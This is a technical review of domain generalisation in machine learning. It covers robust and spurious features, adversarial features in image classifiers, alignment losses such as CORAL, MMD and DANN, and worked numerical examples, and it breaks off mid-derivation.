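# Separating robust from non-robust features for domain generalisation

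## Domains, features and the two meanings of "robust"

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine-learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source it has never seen. Researchers call each source a *domain*. For example, photographs can be one domain and pencil sketches another, or each of several hospitals can be a separate domain. Models often fail on a new domain even when it looks similar to a person. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe an early example in their survey *Domain Generalization*. Torralba and Efros tested a classifier that had learned to recognise people from the Caltech101 image collection, and it scored 99.6% on Caltech101 but 11.8% on LabelMe, a different collection.

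The usual explanation relies on *features*, the properties of an input that a model can use to make its prediction. A gull's beak identifies it as a water bird in any setting. The sea behind the gull also predicts "water bird" in most photo collections, but not when the gull is on a rubbish tip. Many methods, some with several steps, try to make models keep features like the beak, which the field calls robust, and discard features like the sea, which it calls non-robust or spurious. Researchers who study adversarial attacks use "robust feature" for a different property, and readers who confuse the two meanings can easily misread results.

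### The formal setting

A domain is a joint distribution $P(x,y)$ over inputs $x$, such as images, and their labels $y$. It determines how often each input occurs and with which labels. The learner gets labelled samples from $N$ distinct training domains $P_1,\dots,P_N$ and must predict labels in an unseen domain $P_{N+1}$ that differs from all of them. It gets no data from the unseen domain during training, not even unlabelled inputs.

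*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) writes the predictor as a composition, $f = w \circ \phi$. The feature extractor $\phi$, usually a large pretrained network, turns the input into a vector called the *representation*. The classifier $w$ turns that vector into a label. Alignment methods penalise differences between the representations that different domains produce.

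One standard benchmark, PACS, contains 9,991 images in four domains: photos, art, cartoons and sketches. Researchers typically train on three domains and test on the fourth, repeating the process until they have tested on each domain as the unseen one.

A model can generalise to a domain it has no data from only if something stays the same across domains. The joint distribution factors as $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. Between photos and sketches, $P(x)$ changes because the pictures look different, but a picture of a dog is labelled "dog" in both. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, observe that on the prevailing benchmarks a single classifier does well in every domain. (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note one exception among their benchmarks, Colored MNIST, where the domain affects the mapping from image to label.) Zhu and colleagues contrast this stable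 case with *posterior drift*, where $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. For example, two annotators may disagree on whether the same sentence is offensive, and then no function of the sentence alone can be right for both.

They also show that ignoring the domain increases a classifier's error by at most the probability that the best classifier with some information about the domain and the best classifier without it give different answers. If the two always agree, ignoring the domain adds no error. The search for robust features makes most sense under that condition, and most of the evidence also comes from it, since most research on the problem has used images.

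Domain *adaptation* is easily confused with domain generalisation. In adaptation, the learner has unlabelled inputs from the target domain during training. For example, a team adapting a tumour detector to a new hospital would have that hospital's slides but not the diagnoses. According to Zhu and colleagues, the goal of adaptation is also different: low error on one fixed domain, rather than low expected error on a new domain drawn at random.

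The definition of domain generalisation has changed over time. Blanchard and colleagues posed the problem in 2011 for sorting the blood cells of new patients, and they let the predictor use the distribution of a new patient's unlabelled cells at prediction time. Most later work predicts from $x$ alone.

### Empirical risk minimisation

The baseline against which every method has to prove itself is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM: ordinary training on the data of all training domains together. Let $\ell$ be a loss that measures the error on one example, and let $\hat R_i(f)$ be the average loss of a predictor $f$ over the training examples from domain $i$. ERM picks the predictor for which the mean of these domain averages is lowest:

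$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \frac{\hat R_1(f) + \hat R_2(f) + \dots + \hat R_N(f)}{N}.$$

This version gives each domain equal weight. A simpler one pools all the examples regardless of domain. Neither version distinguishes the beak from the sea, so ERM will use the sea if that lowers the average training error.

A low average error can also hide a high error on some domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives a toy example with two predictors. The first has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while the second has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is only 0.25, even though its worst-domain error is higher. Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal, and the field has not settled on one. Zhou and colleagues list both average accuracy and worst-domain accuracy as common measures.

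### Robust to small changes in the input

An adversarial example is an image to which someone has added a tiny, deliberately chosen change, invisible to a person, that makes a classifier get it wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced these failures to the features that classifiers learn. They consider two classes, $y \in \{-1,+1\}$, and a single data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A feature is any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. They then define:

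- A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$. In words, it correlates with the label.
- A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma$. It still correlates with the label after an adversary has chosen the most damaging change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$.
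- A *useful, non-robust* feature is ρ-useful for some $\rho$ bounded away from zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

Their claim is that ordinary image datasets are full of useful, non-robust features, and that classifiers learn them because they work.

To test this, they built a training set in which only such features could help. They took an image, say of a dog, and picked a target class, say "cat". They added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier output "cat", then relabelled the image as a cat. To a person, the dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this dataset and tested it on the original test images.

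On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, normal training reaches 95.3% accuracy, and guessing would give 10%. The classifier trained on the relabelled images reached 63.3% when target classes were chosen at random and 43.7% when the source class determined the target (for example, every dog was relabelled as a cat). On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures for normal training, random targets and fixed targets were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%.

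The fixed-target result is more convincing, even though its test accuracy is lower. With random targets, the perturbation can add a little perturbation-robust signal for the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Goh that found a classifier can get a small amount of test accuracy from this signal. With fixed targets, the perturbation-robust features point to the wrong class throughout, so a classifier that relied on them would do worse on the real test set.

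*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the experiment measures usefulness only in supervised classification, and proposes to call a feature truly useful only if it gives good representations under several ways of learning. This is a fair complaint about the word "feature", but it does not refute the narrower finding that a classifier can learn from these patterns alone and still do well on ordinary images.

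### Robust across domains

Those definitions involve only one distribution, $\mathcal{D}$. The fragile patterns in CIFAR-10 predict labels well on new CIFAR-10 images and fail only under attack. In domain generalisation, a *robust feature* is instead one whose relation to the label holds across domains, including unseen ones, so the property that Ilyas and colleagues define is better called *perturbation-robustness*. The sea behind the gull is perturbation-robust, because changing each pixel slightly will not remove it, but it is not robust across domains, because it stops predicting the label at the rubbish tip.

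Training for one kind of robustness can even damage the other. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) examined twenty adversarially trained models, meaning models trained on images perturbed to fool them. Across five image benchmarks, these models relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained models did.

A linear model with "core" and "spurious" features provides a possible explanation. If the model uses only the core features, the attacker uses the whole perturbation budget on them, which makes the spurious features comparatively reliable. Spreading the weight over both kinds forces the attacker to split the budget. This holds when the budget limits the total size of the perturbation (the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms). The $\ell_\infty$ norm limits only the change to each feature, so the attacker can perturb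 more features without perturbing the others less. In that case, the model relies on spurious features only when their scale is larger than that of the core features.

The trade-off does not always hold. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied a simplified version in which they fit a classifier, perturb the training data against it, and fit a second classifier to the result. When the spurious feature correlated only moderately with the label, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduced reliance on it. When the correlation was extreme, they did so only if the core feature was easier to separate. This work rests on linear theory and synthetic Gaussian data, so for real image classifiers it is still safer to expect the background reliance that Moayeri and colleagues measured. In either case, we can infer little about unseen domains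 from a result about perturbation-robust features until someone tests it there.

### Four kinds of feature

A feature can be robust across domains without being the same in every domain, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the difference between these two properties. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) sorts features by two separate criteria, whether they predict the label out of domain and whether they vary between domains. Formally, these criteria are statistical dependence on the label $y$ and on the domain $d$, both in the population of all possible domains.

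One of their datasets, iWildCam, illustrates all four combinations. The task is to name the animal species in photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. Each camera is a domain, and the training set includes 243 of them. All the images from one camera have nearly the same background.

| | Does not vary between domains | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the label out of domain** | The animal in the foreground | The habitat in the background, such as savanna or forest |
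| **Does not predict the label out of domain** | The direction in which the animal faces | Whether the background has two trees or three |

The animal itself is the easy case, and every method is designed to keep it. The direction it faces is mostly harmless noise. The number of trees is the typical non-robust feature. It is unrelated to the species across all possible cameras, but in a limited sample of cameras some tree counts will correlate with some species by chance, and a model can learn that correlation.

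Habitat is a difficult case because it varies widely between cameras, yet its link to species carries over to new cameras. Each camera is fixed in one place, some in dry Kenyan savanna and another in leafy Guatemalan forest. Wild African elephants do not live in Guatemala, so habitat helps identify an animal, and it may be the best clue in the picture when the animal is blurred or half hidden. A method that erases every difference between domains erases the habitat along with the individual trees. In their augmentation experiments, Gao and colleagues found that removing habitat lowers accuracy on unseen cameras.

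This also happens outside wildlife photography. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, stain colour varies by hospital and is spurious. But one of the three training hospitals also has many more patients with later-stage cancer, so the tissue features associated with cancer stage vary by hospital too, even though they help identify a tumour.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, divide features by distribution alone and assume that the label depends only on features distributed identically in every domain. This assumption excludes features such as habitat, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their scheme does separate out features that look the same in all the training domains but change in the unseen one, a hazard that the table leaves inside the "trees" cell. If every training domain contains black cats and white dogs,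 for example, coat colour does not differ between domains, so matching the training domains to one another will not expose it.

Other work also favours keeping features that vary across domains but predict the label, as Gao and colleagues do. *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization* (2021) proposes mDSDI, a method that extracts domain-specific features informative about the label alongside the invariant ones. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that forcing features to be invariant raises the error on the training domains by at least the amount of label information that the constraint discards. The argument does not establish how much the constraint reduces error on the unseen domain, so it does not show whether the constraint is worthwhile overall.

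The question "does it predict the label out of domain?" is also ambiguous. Gao and colleagues answer it for a mixture of all the domains. Suppose a feature agrees with the label in nine domains out of ten and predicts the wrong label in the tenth. It still correlates with the label in the mixture, so it would go in the top row of the table, even though the relation doesn't hold in every domain. Keeping the feature is sensible if the goal is average accuracy, but it hurts accuracy in the worst domain. If that domain matters most, the right definition is the stricter one, which requires the relation to hold in every domain.

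A single rule that deletes whatever differs between domains treats the habitat and the trees the same way, which gives some reason to split the work into stages. The stages can be a series of projections, each removing some directions from what the previous one left of the representation, or a series of training phases, each with its own objective. They can also be steps in aligning the domains, where a method matches them layer by layer through the network or one pair of domains at a time.

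## Why non-robust features can harm accuracy on unseen domains

A non-robust feature harms accuracy only when its relation to the label changes, because the classifier still gives the feature the weight it learned in training. An example with two features shows how large the loss can be, and how much accuracy is lost by removing the feature when the relation stays the same.

### A worked example

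Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A stable feature, $x_1$, follows a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance 1 in every domain. A second feature, $x_2$, has mean $2y$ and variance 1 in the training domains. The two features are independent given the label. In the gull example, $x_1$ would be the beak and $x_2$ would be the sea, which is the stronger clue in training.

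A linear rule computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign of the result. If $x_2$ has mean $my$ in some domain, the accuracy of the rule there is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w_1 + m\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. In training, $m = 2$, and the fraction is largest when the weights are 1 and 2. That rule scores $\Phi(\sqrt{5})$, or 98.7%, while $x_1$ alone scores $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%. Given enough data, ERM learns the combined rule. The table gives the results in four possible unseen domains. The last column is the score of the best linear rule for that domain, which a learner could find only with labelled data from it.

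| Mean of $x_2$ in the unseen domain | Combined rule from training | $x_1$ alone | Best linear rule for that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2y$ (no change) | 98.7% | 84.1% | 98.7% |
| $0.62y$ (weaker) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 88.0% |
| $0$ (uninformative) | 67.3% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $-2y$ (reversed) | 9.0% | 84.1% | 98.7% |

When the sign flips, the combined rule does far worse than guessing, because $x_2$, which has twice the weight, now points to the wrong class. If nothing changes, dropping $x_2$ lowers accuracy by 14.6 percentage points. Accuracy is the same with or without $x_2$ at $m \approx 0.62$, so $x_2$ can lose more than two thirds of its strength before removing it improves accuracy.

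Whether removing $x_2$ helps also depends on how often the relation changes. Suppose it reverses in some new domains and stays the same in the rest. Removing $x_2$ then raises average accuracy only if the relation reverses in more than about 16% of the new domains. If $x_2$ becomes uninformative instead, the threshold is about 46%. Removing $x_2$ raises worst-domain accuracy if the relation reverses in even one new domain.

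The case for removing non-robust features therefore depends on whether the relation will shift far enough, or often enough, to outweigh the lost information. If $m = 2$ in every training domain, we cannot tell from the data whether it will.

### When ordinary training is enough

Whether ERM uses a non-robust feature at all depends on how the data arise. Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, analyse this with causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. They assume that the input combines robust and spurious features without losing information about either, and that the domain has no direct effect on the label. They then distinguish three cases:

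- **Causal.** The robust features cause the label, and the label causes the spurious features. Vaccination rates affect how far a disease spreads, and the spread affects how many people cough, but the amount of coughing also changes with the season.
- **Anticausal.** The label causes both kinds of feature, as a medical condition causes its symptoms.
- **Fully informative.** The robust features cause both the label and the spurious features. Severe illness leads to readmission to hospital and also to a long stay, so length of stay correlates with readmission without causing it.

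ERM is sufficient only in the fully informative case, where length of stay doesn't help predict readmission once we know how severe the illness is. In the other two cases, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the robust features lack, and ERM will use it.

The two-feature example is anticausal, since $y$ generates both features. $x_2$ becomes harmless if it instead equals $2x_1$ plus independent noise of variance 1. It still has mean $2y$, and on its own it still predicts the label correctly 81.4% of the time. But the best weights are now 1 on $x_1$ and 0 on $x_2$, so no later change in $x_2$ can reduce the rule's accuracy.

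Salaudeen and Koyejo also simulated the causal case. A regression on the robust feature alone gave it a weight of 1.04. ERM gave the robust feature a weight of 0.29 and the spurious one 0.71. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain, did no better, with weights of 0.28 and 0.71.

Their own method relies on a property of both harmful cases: within a class, the robust and spurious features are independent. They train two feature extractors, $\phi_r$ and $\phi_s$, to minimise

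$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat R_i(w \circ \phi_r) + \hat R_i\big(w_i \circ (\phi_r, \phi_s)\big) + \beta\, \mathrm{Dep}(\phi_r, \phi_s \mid y)\Big].$$

The first term trains one classifier $w$, shared by all domains, on $\phi_r$ alone. The second trains a separate classifier $w_i$ for each domain on both outputs, which pushes $\phi_s$ to capture the label information that $\phi_r$ leaves out. The third, weighted by $\beta$, penalises statistical dependence between the two outputs within each class. At test time, the method keeps only $\phi_r$ and $w$. In the simulation, the method gave weights of 1.01 and 0.06.

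Salaudeen and Koyejo also tested the new method on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Random label errors limit any rule based on shape to 75% accuracy. ERM scored 10.0% in its worst domain, the same as a rule using only colour would score in the third. The new method scored 45.1% (± 6.7 points) in its worst domain. This rose to 65.7% when they chose the hyperparameters with test-domain data, so model selection accounts for much of the remaining gap to 75%.

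Real datasets do not come with a causal graph, though. Salaudeen and Koyejo class Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife-camera images, as fully informative, so ERM should be enough there. But ERM scored 44.2% on average, against 49.2% for their method. Either the dataset does not follow that graph, or the theoretical result does not hold for deep networks trained on finite data. Skipping the search for non-robust features just because a graph seems to fit would be risky.

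### Useful features that vary between domains

Even where some non-robust features harm accuracy on unseen domains, a method that removes them may also remove useful features such as habitat. Gao and colleagues edited the training images to measure how much habitat helps accuracy.

They cut animals out of the iWildCam photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one version, the new background could come from any training camera, which breaks the link between species and habitat. In the other, it had to come from a camera that had also photographed that species, which randomises details such as the number of trees but roughly preserves habitat. They did the same with BirdCalls, a set of bird recordings from different microphones, pasting each call onto a recording from either any region or the same region. The scores below are macro F1 on unseen cameras and microphones. Macro F1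 combines precision and recall for each species, then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Training data | iWildCam | BirdCalls |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Pasted onto any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Pasted onto a background that preserves habitat | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Preserving habitat adds 1.8 points on iWildCam and 4.1 on BirdCalls, so the objection that indiscriminate removal discards something useful is correct. But randomising every background still beat unedited training by 4.5 and 5.9 points, more than half of the total gain on each dataset. These results favour removing everything that varies over removing nothing.

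This is the opposite of what the theory in the same work might lead one to expect. Gao and colleagues analyse a linear model with unlimited data from each of $D$ training domains. A model that ignores every domain-dependent feature has a fixed excess error $C$, however many domains it sees. For ordinary training, they prove only that the excess error is at least

$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right) \quad \text{when } D < p,$$

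where $p$ is the number of dimensions of the domain-dependent features. Ordinary training fails here because of chance correlations in a small set of domains, like those between tree counts and species. More photographs from the same cameras will not remove them. Randomising only the spurious features reduces the dimensions that matter to those of the robust ones. With enough domains, the excess error then shrinks at a rate of $\log D / D$.

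The assumption of unlimited data explains the mismatch. In simulations with only 5,000 examples in total, ignoring all domain-dependent features beat ordinary training when there were few domains, but fell behind as the number of domains grew. Real datasets may be closer to that situation.

The method also requires someone to know in advance which features are spurious. For the hospital slides in Camelyon17, this knowledge comes from pathologists' understanding of staining. Gao and colleagues randomly varied the stain colour but left cell shapes unchanged, which raised accuracy at an unseen hospital to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best competing method. The benefit was much smaller when they fine-tuned CLIP, a stronger, large backbone pretrained on images and text. With CLIP, the same edit raised accuracy only from 96.0% to 97.1%, and the habitat-preserving edit raised macro F1 on iWildCam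 from 43.5 to 45.5.

### The fault may lie in the final classifier

Another objection is that non-robust features do harm only because of how the last layer weights them. In the two-feature example, the classifier has access to both features, and the error comes entirely from the weights 1 and 2. If deep networks behave the same way, changing the representation may be unnecessary.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the standard version, the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. They trained a network with ERM and measured its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird type and background it classified least accurately. They then tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background.

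| Training images whose background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, original backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

A network trained only on images in which bird and background matched still learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained on balanced data, but its predictions gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the trained network and refit only its last layer, on a small set of images in which bird and background are unrelated. This matched or beat the leading methods on standard benchmarks for spurious correlation.

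However, ERM can fail to learn a robust feature when a much simpler feature predicts the label perfectly in training. In another test, each image had an easy pattern in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half, and only the harder one was reliable. When the easy pattern predicted the training labels perfectly, the network scored 0% on the worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues could still recover the harder pattern from the network's representation when it was a digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably when it was a photograph of a car or truck.

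Waterbirds also differs from domain generalisation because its test images contain the same kinds of birds and backgrounds as its training images, but in different proportions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) ran the corresponding test on unseen domains in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*. They trained a network with ERM on the training domains, froze its representation and fitted a new linear classifier on top. They let this classifier use labelled examples from the test domain, which they call cheating.

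The cheating classifier beat the best existing methods by around 10–15%. It usually came close to a whole network trained with the same access, though it trailed by about 5% on a few domains. The ERM training must have contributed something useful, because the same cheat did not ensure good results on pretrained features without that training. The results therefore cannot be explained only by the representation being large enough for a linear classifier to fit anything.

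The experiment shows that the information is present, but not that a learner could find the right weights without test-domain data, or that the useful features were robust. In the last row of the worked example, the best rule scores 98.7% by using the non-robust feature $x_2$ in reverse, with a negative weight. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted one classifier to all the domains together, which limits such reversals, but the classifier could still have used features that predict the label only in the test domain.

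Both results count against deleting features too early. If labelled data from the new domain arrives later, a classifier refitted on a representation that keeps $x_2$ can score 98.7% after a reversal, while one refitted without $x_2$ can score at most 84.1%.

For the case without such data, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a method of their own, called DARE. Let $z = \phi(x)$ be the frozen representation, with mean $\mu_i$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_i$ in domain $i$. They rescale each training domain by $\Sigma_i^{-1/2}$, so that the features have unit variance and no correlation with one another. They then fit a single linear classifier $B$ for $k$ classes:

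$$\min_B \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[\ell(B^\top \Sigma_i^{-1/2} z,\, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{softmax}(B^\top \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\mu_i) = \tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1} \text{ for every } i.$$

DARE's constraint requires the average input of each domain to get equal probabilities for all classes, so a shift in the average alone should not favour any class. For the unseen domain, whose covariance is unknown, DARE uses the average of the adjustments from the training domains. On frozen features, it matched or beat earlier methods. Several methods that had done poorly when they trained a whole network also improved on frozen features, and often beat ERM. This suggests that any benefit they have comes mostly from a better final classifier.

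Even so, refitting the last layer does not avoid the basic problem. A zero weight on $x_2$ has the same effect on predictions as deleting it, and the learner still needs information about which weights to shrink. Kirichenko and colleagues get this information from images in which the spurious correlation is absent, which usually requires labelling the background as well as the bird. Follow-up work such as *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) tries to do without those labels. DARE uses the differences between training domains, as alignment methods do.

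### Whether adversarial training helps

If the features that fail under adversarial attack were also the ones that fail in new domains, they would be easy to find. Adversarial training would discourage the network from using them, which should raise accuracy on unseen domains.

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, tested this on four standard image benchmarks and on Camelyon17. They compared ordinary training with training on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with each pixel changed by at most 2/255 of its range. The first two results columns show accuracy on clean images from unseen domains. The last shows the adversarially trained model's accuracy on unseen domains under a strong attack, under which the ordinary models scored below 1%.

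| Dataset | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| OfficeHome | 58.9% | 52.2% | 34.0% |
| VLCS | 74.6% | 69.2% | 47.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Camelyon17 | 93.6% | 91.4% | 61.0% |

Resistance to attack largely carried over to new domains, except on TerraIncognita, but clean accuracy fell on every dataset. The TRADES method made the models more resistant in the training domains but lowered clean accuracy further on every dataset except VLCS, where the two methods were about equal.

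Part of this loss occurs even without a change of domain. On TerraIncognita, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on the training domains and 16.6 on the unseen ones. The extra loss on unseen domains was clearest on PACS, where accuracy fell by 1.9 points on the training domains and 5.0 on the unseen one. Adversarial training therefore seems to lower accuracy in general, with no compensating gain in new domains. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls less on Camelyon17 because differences between hospitals' slides resemble small pixel changes.

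A dispute about what adversarial attacks exploit helps explain why the two kinds of robustness do not always occur together. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* criticises Ilyas and colleagues for testing non-robust features only in supervised classification. It compares four ways of training on images, including filling in hidden patches and removing added noise. For each, it divides the accuracy obtained from one kind of feature by the accuracy obtained from the original images, and the lowest of the four ratios is the score for that kind of feature. On CIFAR-10, perturbation-robust features score 0.791 and non-robust features score 0.307, so the non-robust features look more like shortcuts for one type of training than general properties of the images.

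Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had already found evidence that robust and non-robust features overlap. They used the random relabelling of Ilyas and colleagues to train a classifier on non-robust features, then tested it on images rebuilt so that only features robust to perturbation predicted the label. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the classifier should have done no better than chance. It scored 21–23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 24–31% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%.

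With fixed target classes, the score should have fallen below chance, but it was 11–14% on CIFAR-10 and 22–24% on the ImageNet version. The CIFAR-10 margin is small, but the ImageNet result is hard to explain without some overlap. Springer and colleagues conclude that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. Such a feature could stay predictive across domains even though an attacker can easily disturb it.

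Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that attacks exploit two separate weaknesses. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' predictions. An attack that did so had probably altered a predictive pattern in the data, while one that affected only the original had exploited a quirk of that network. With changes of at most 1/255 per pixel, 64% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 had little effect on the copies. The share fell to almost zero at 8/255.

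Crawford and colleagues also repeated the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues and got 62.0% accuracy with random target classes and 33.4% with fixed ones, so the original finding holds. A classifier trained normally on images rebuilt from perturbation-robust features kept only 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, against 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* took such results as a sign that perturbation-robust features are not enough to make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues disagree, arguing that the rebuilt images still contain fragile features because the robust features are partly made of them. This fits the overlap that Springer and colleagues found.

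None of these three studies tests a classifier on an unseen domain, so they cannot show how many fragile features fail there. But their results do show that fragility under attack is a poor guide to which features to remove. Without outside knowledge such as the pathologists', a learner has to look for non-robust features in the differences between its training domains.

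## What a single alignment step does and what it removes

An alignment loss turns the differences between training domains into a number that training can reduce. Let $z = \phi(x)$ be the representation. Most alignment methods minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat R_i(w\circ\phi) + \lambda\,A(\phi),$$

where the first term is the ERM objective, $A$ is the alignment loss and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Neither term is enough alone. A network that maps every image to the same vector has an alignment loss of zero and cannot classify anything. The classification loss alone tends to overfit the source domain, according to *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016).

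### The main alignment losses

The simplest losses compare summary statistics. Correlation alignment, or CORAL, began as a method for domain adaptation. *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2015) applied a linear transformation to the source features to bring their covariance matrix close to that of the target features. Sun and Saenko then turned the idea into a loss for neural networks in *Deep CORAL* (2016). For two domains with covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, and a representation with $d$ dimensions, the loss is

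$$\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2\|_F^2.$$

The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix.

Suppose the representation has two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in both domains. Their correlation is +0.5 in one domain and −0.5 in the other:

$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

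The squared norm is 2, and dividing by $4d^2 = 16$ gives a loss of 0.125. Each feature has the same mean and variance in both domains, so the whole loss comes from the difference in the covariance between the two features.

In domain generalisation, the loss compares the training domains with one another instead. The usual version also penalises differences between their means.

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, can compare whole distributions. It uses a kernel $k(z,z')$, a measure of how similar two vectors are. Let $K_{ij}$ be the average of $k(z,z')$ when $z$ comes from domain $i$ and $z'$ comes independently from domain $j$. For domains 1 and 2,

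$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = K_{11} + K_{22} - 2K_{12}.$$

If the domains have the same distribution, vectors are as similar across domains as within them, and the terms cancel. With the common Gaussian kernel, they cancel only when the distributions are identical. Other kernels detect fewer differences. The kernel $z^\top z'$ compares only the means, and its square compares only the second moments. In the two-feature example, the squared kernel gives 2, the same as CORAL before scaling.

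*Domain-adversarial training*, or DANN, uses a second classifier $g$ that predicts the domain from the representation:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\,\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat R_i(w\circ\phi) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{P_i}\big[\ell(g(z),i)\big].$$

Training adjusts $g$ to lower its error and $\phi$ to raise it. A *gradient reversal layer* between $\phi$ and $g$ allows both updates in a single backward pass. It leaves $z$ unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass. The lowest cross-entropy loss any $g$ can reach is $\log N - I(z;D)$, where $I(z;D)$ is the mutual information between the representation and the domain $D$. If $g$ were always optimal, DANN would therefore penalise exactly the domain information in $z$.

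The training loop is similar for all three losses:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled images from each training domain.
2. Compute the representations and the average classification loss.
3. Compute the alignment loss, usually for each pair of domains. For DANN, compute the loss of $g$ instead.
4. Update $w$ to reduce the classification loss and $\phi$ to reduce the combined objective. For DANN, update $g$ as well.
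5. Repeat until training ends, then keep only $\phi$ and $w$.

Implementations such as the one in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (2026) estimate each covariance matrix from a single batch, which can be too small for a reliable estimate. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, draw 32 images per domain and use 384-dimensional representations. A covariance matrix of that size has 73,920 distinct entries, far more than 32 images can determine, so much of the measured difference between two such matrices would be noise.

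### Feature moments and classifier gradients

Matching the features of two domains also brings their loss functions closer together. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, work this out for a linear classifier with softmax outputs. Let $p$ be its vector of predicted probabilities for one image, and $e_y$ the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The first and second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the classifier's weights are

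$$\nabla \ell = (p - e_y)\otimes z, \qquad H = \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\otimes zz^\top,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the left factor by the whole of the right one. The gradient contains $z$, and the Hessian $H$ contains $zz^\top$, whose average is the second moment of the features. CORAL is therefore approximately Hessian matching. The match is only approximate because $H$ also depends on the predictions.

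Chen and colleagues use this link to bound how badly a classifier can transfer. Let $T$ be the largest amount by which a near-optimal classifier's excess loss in the unseen domain can exceed its excess loss in the training domains. If one classifier $\theta^*$ is optimal in every training domain, then

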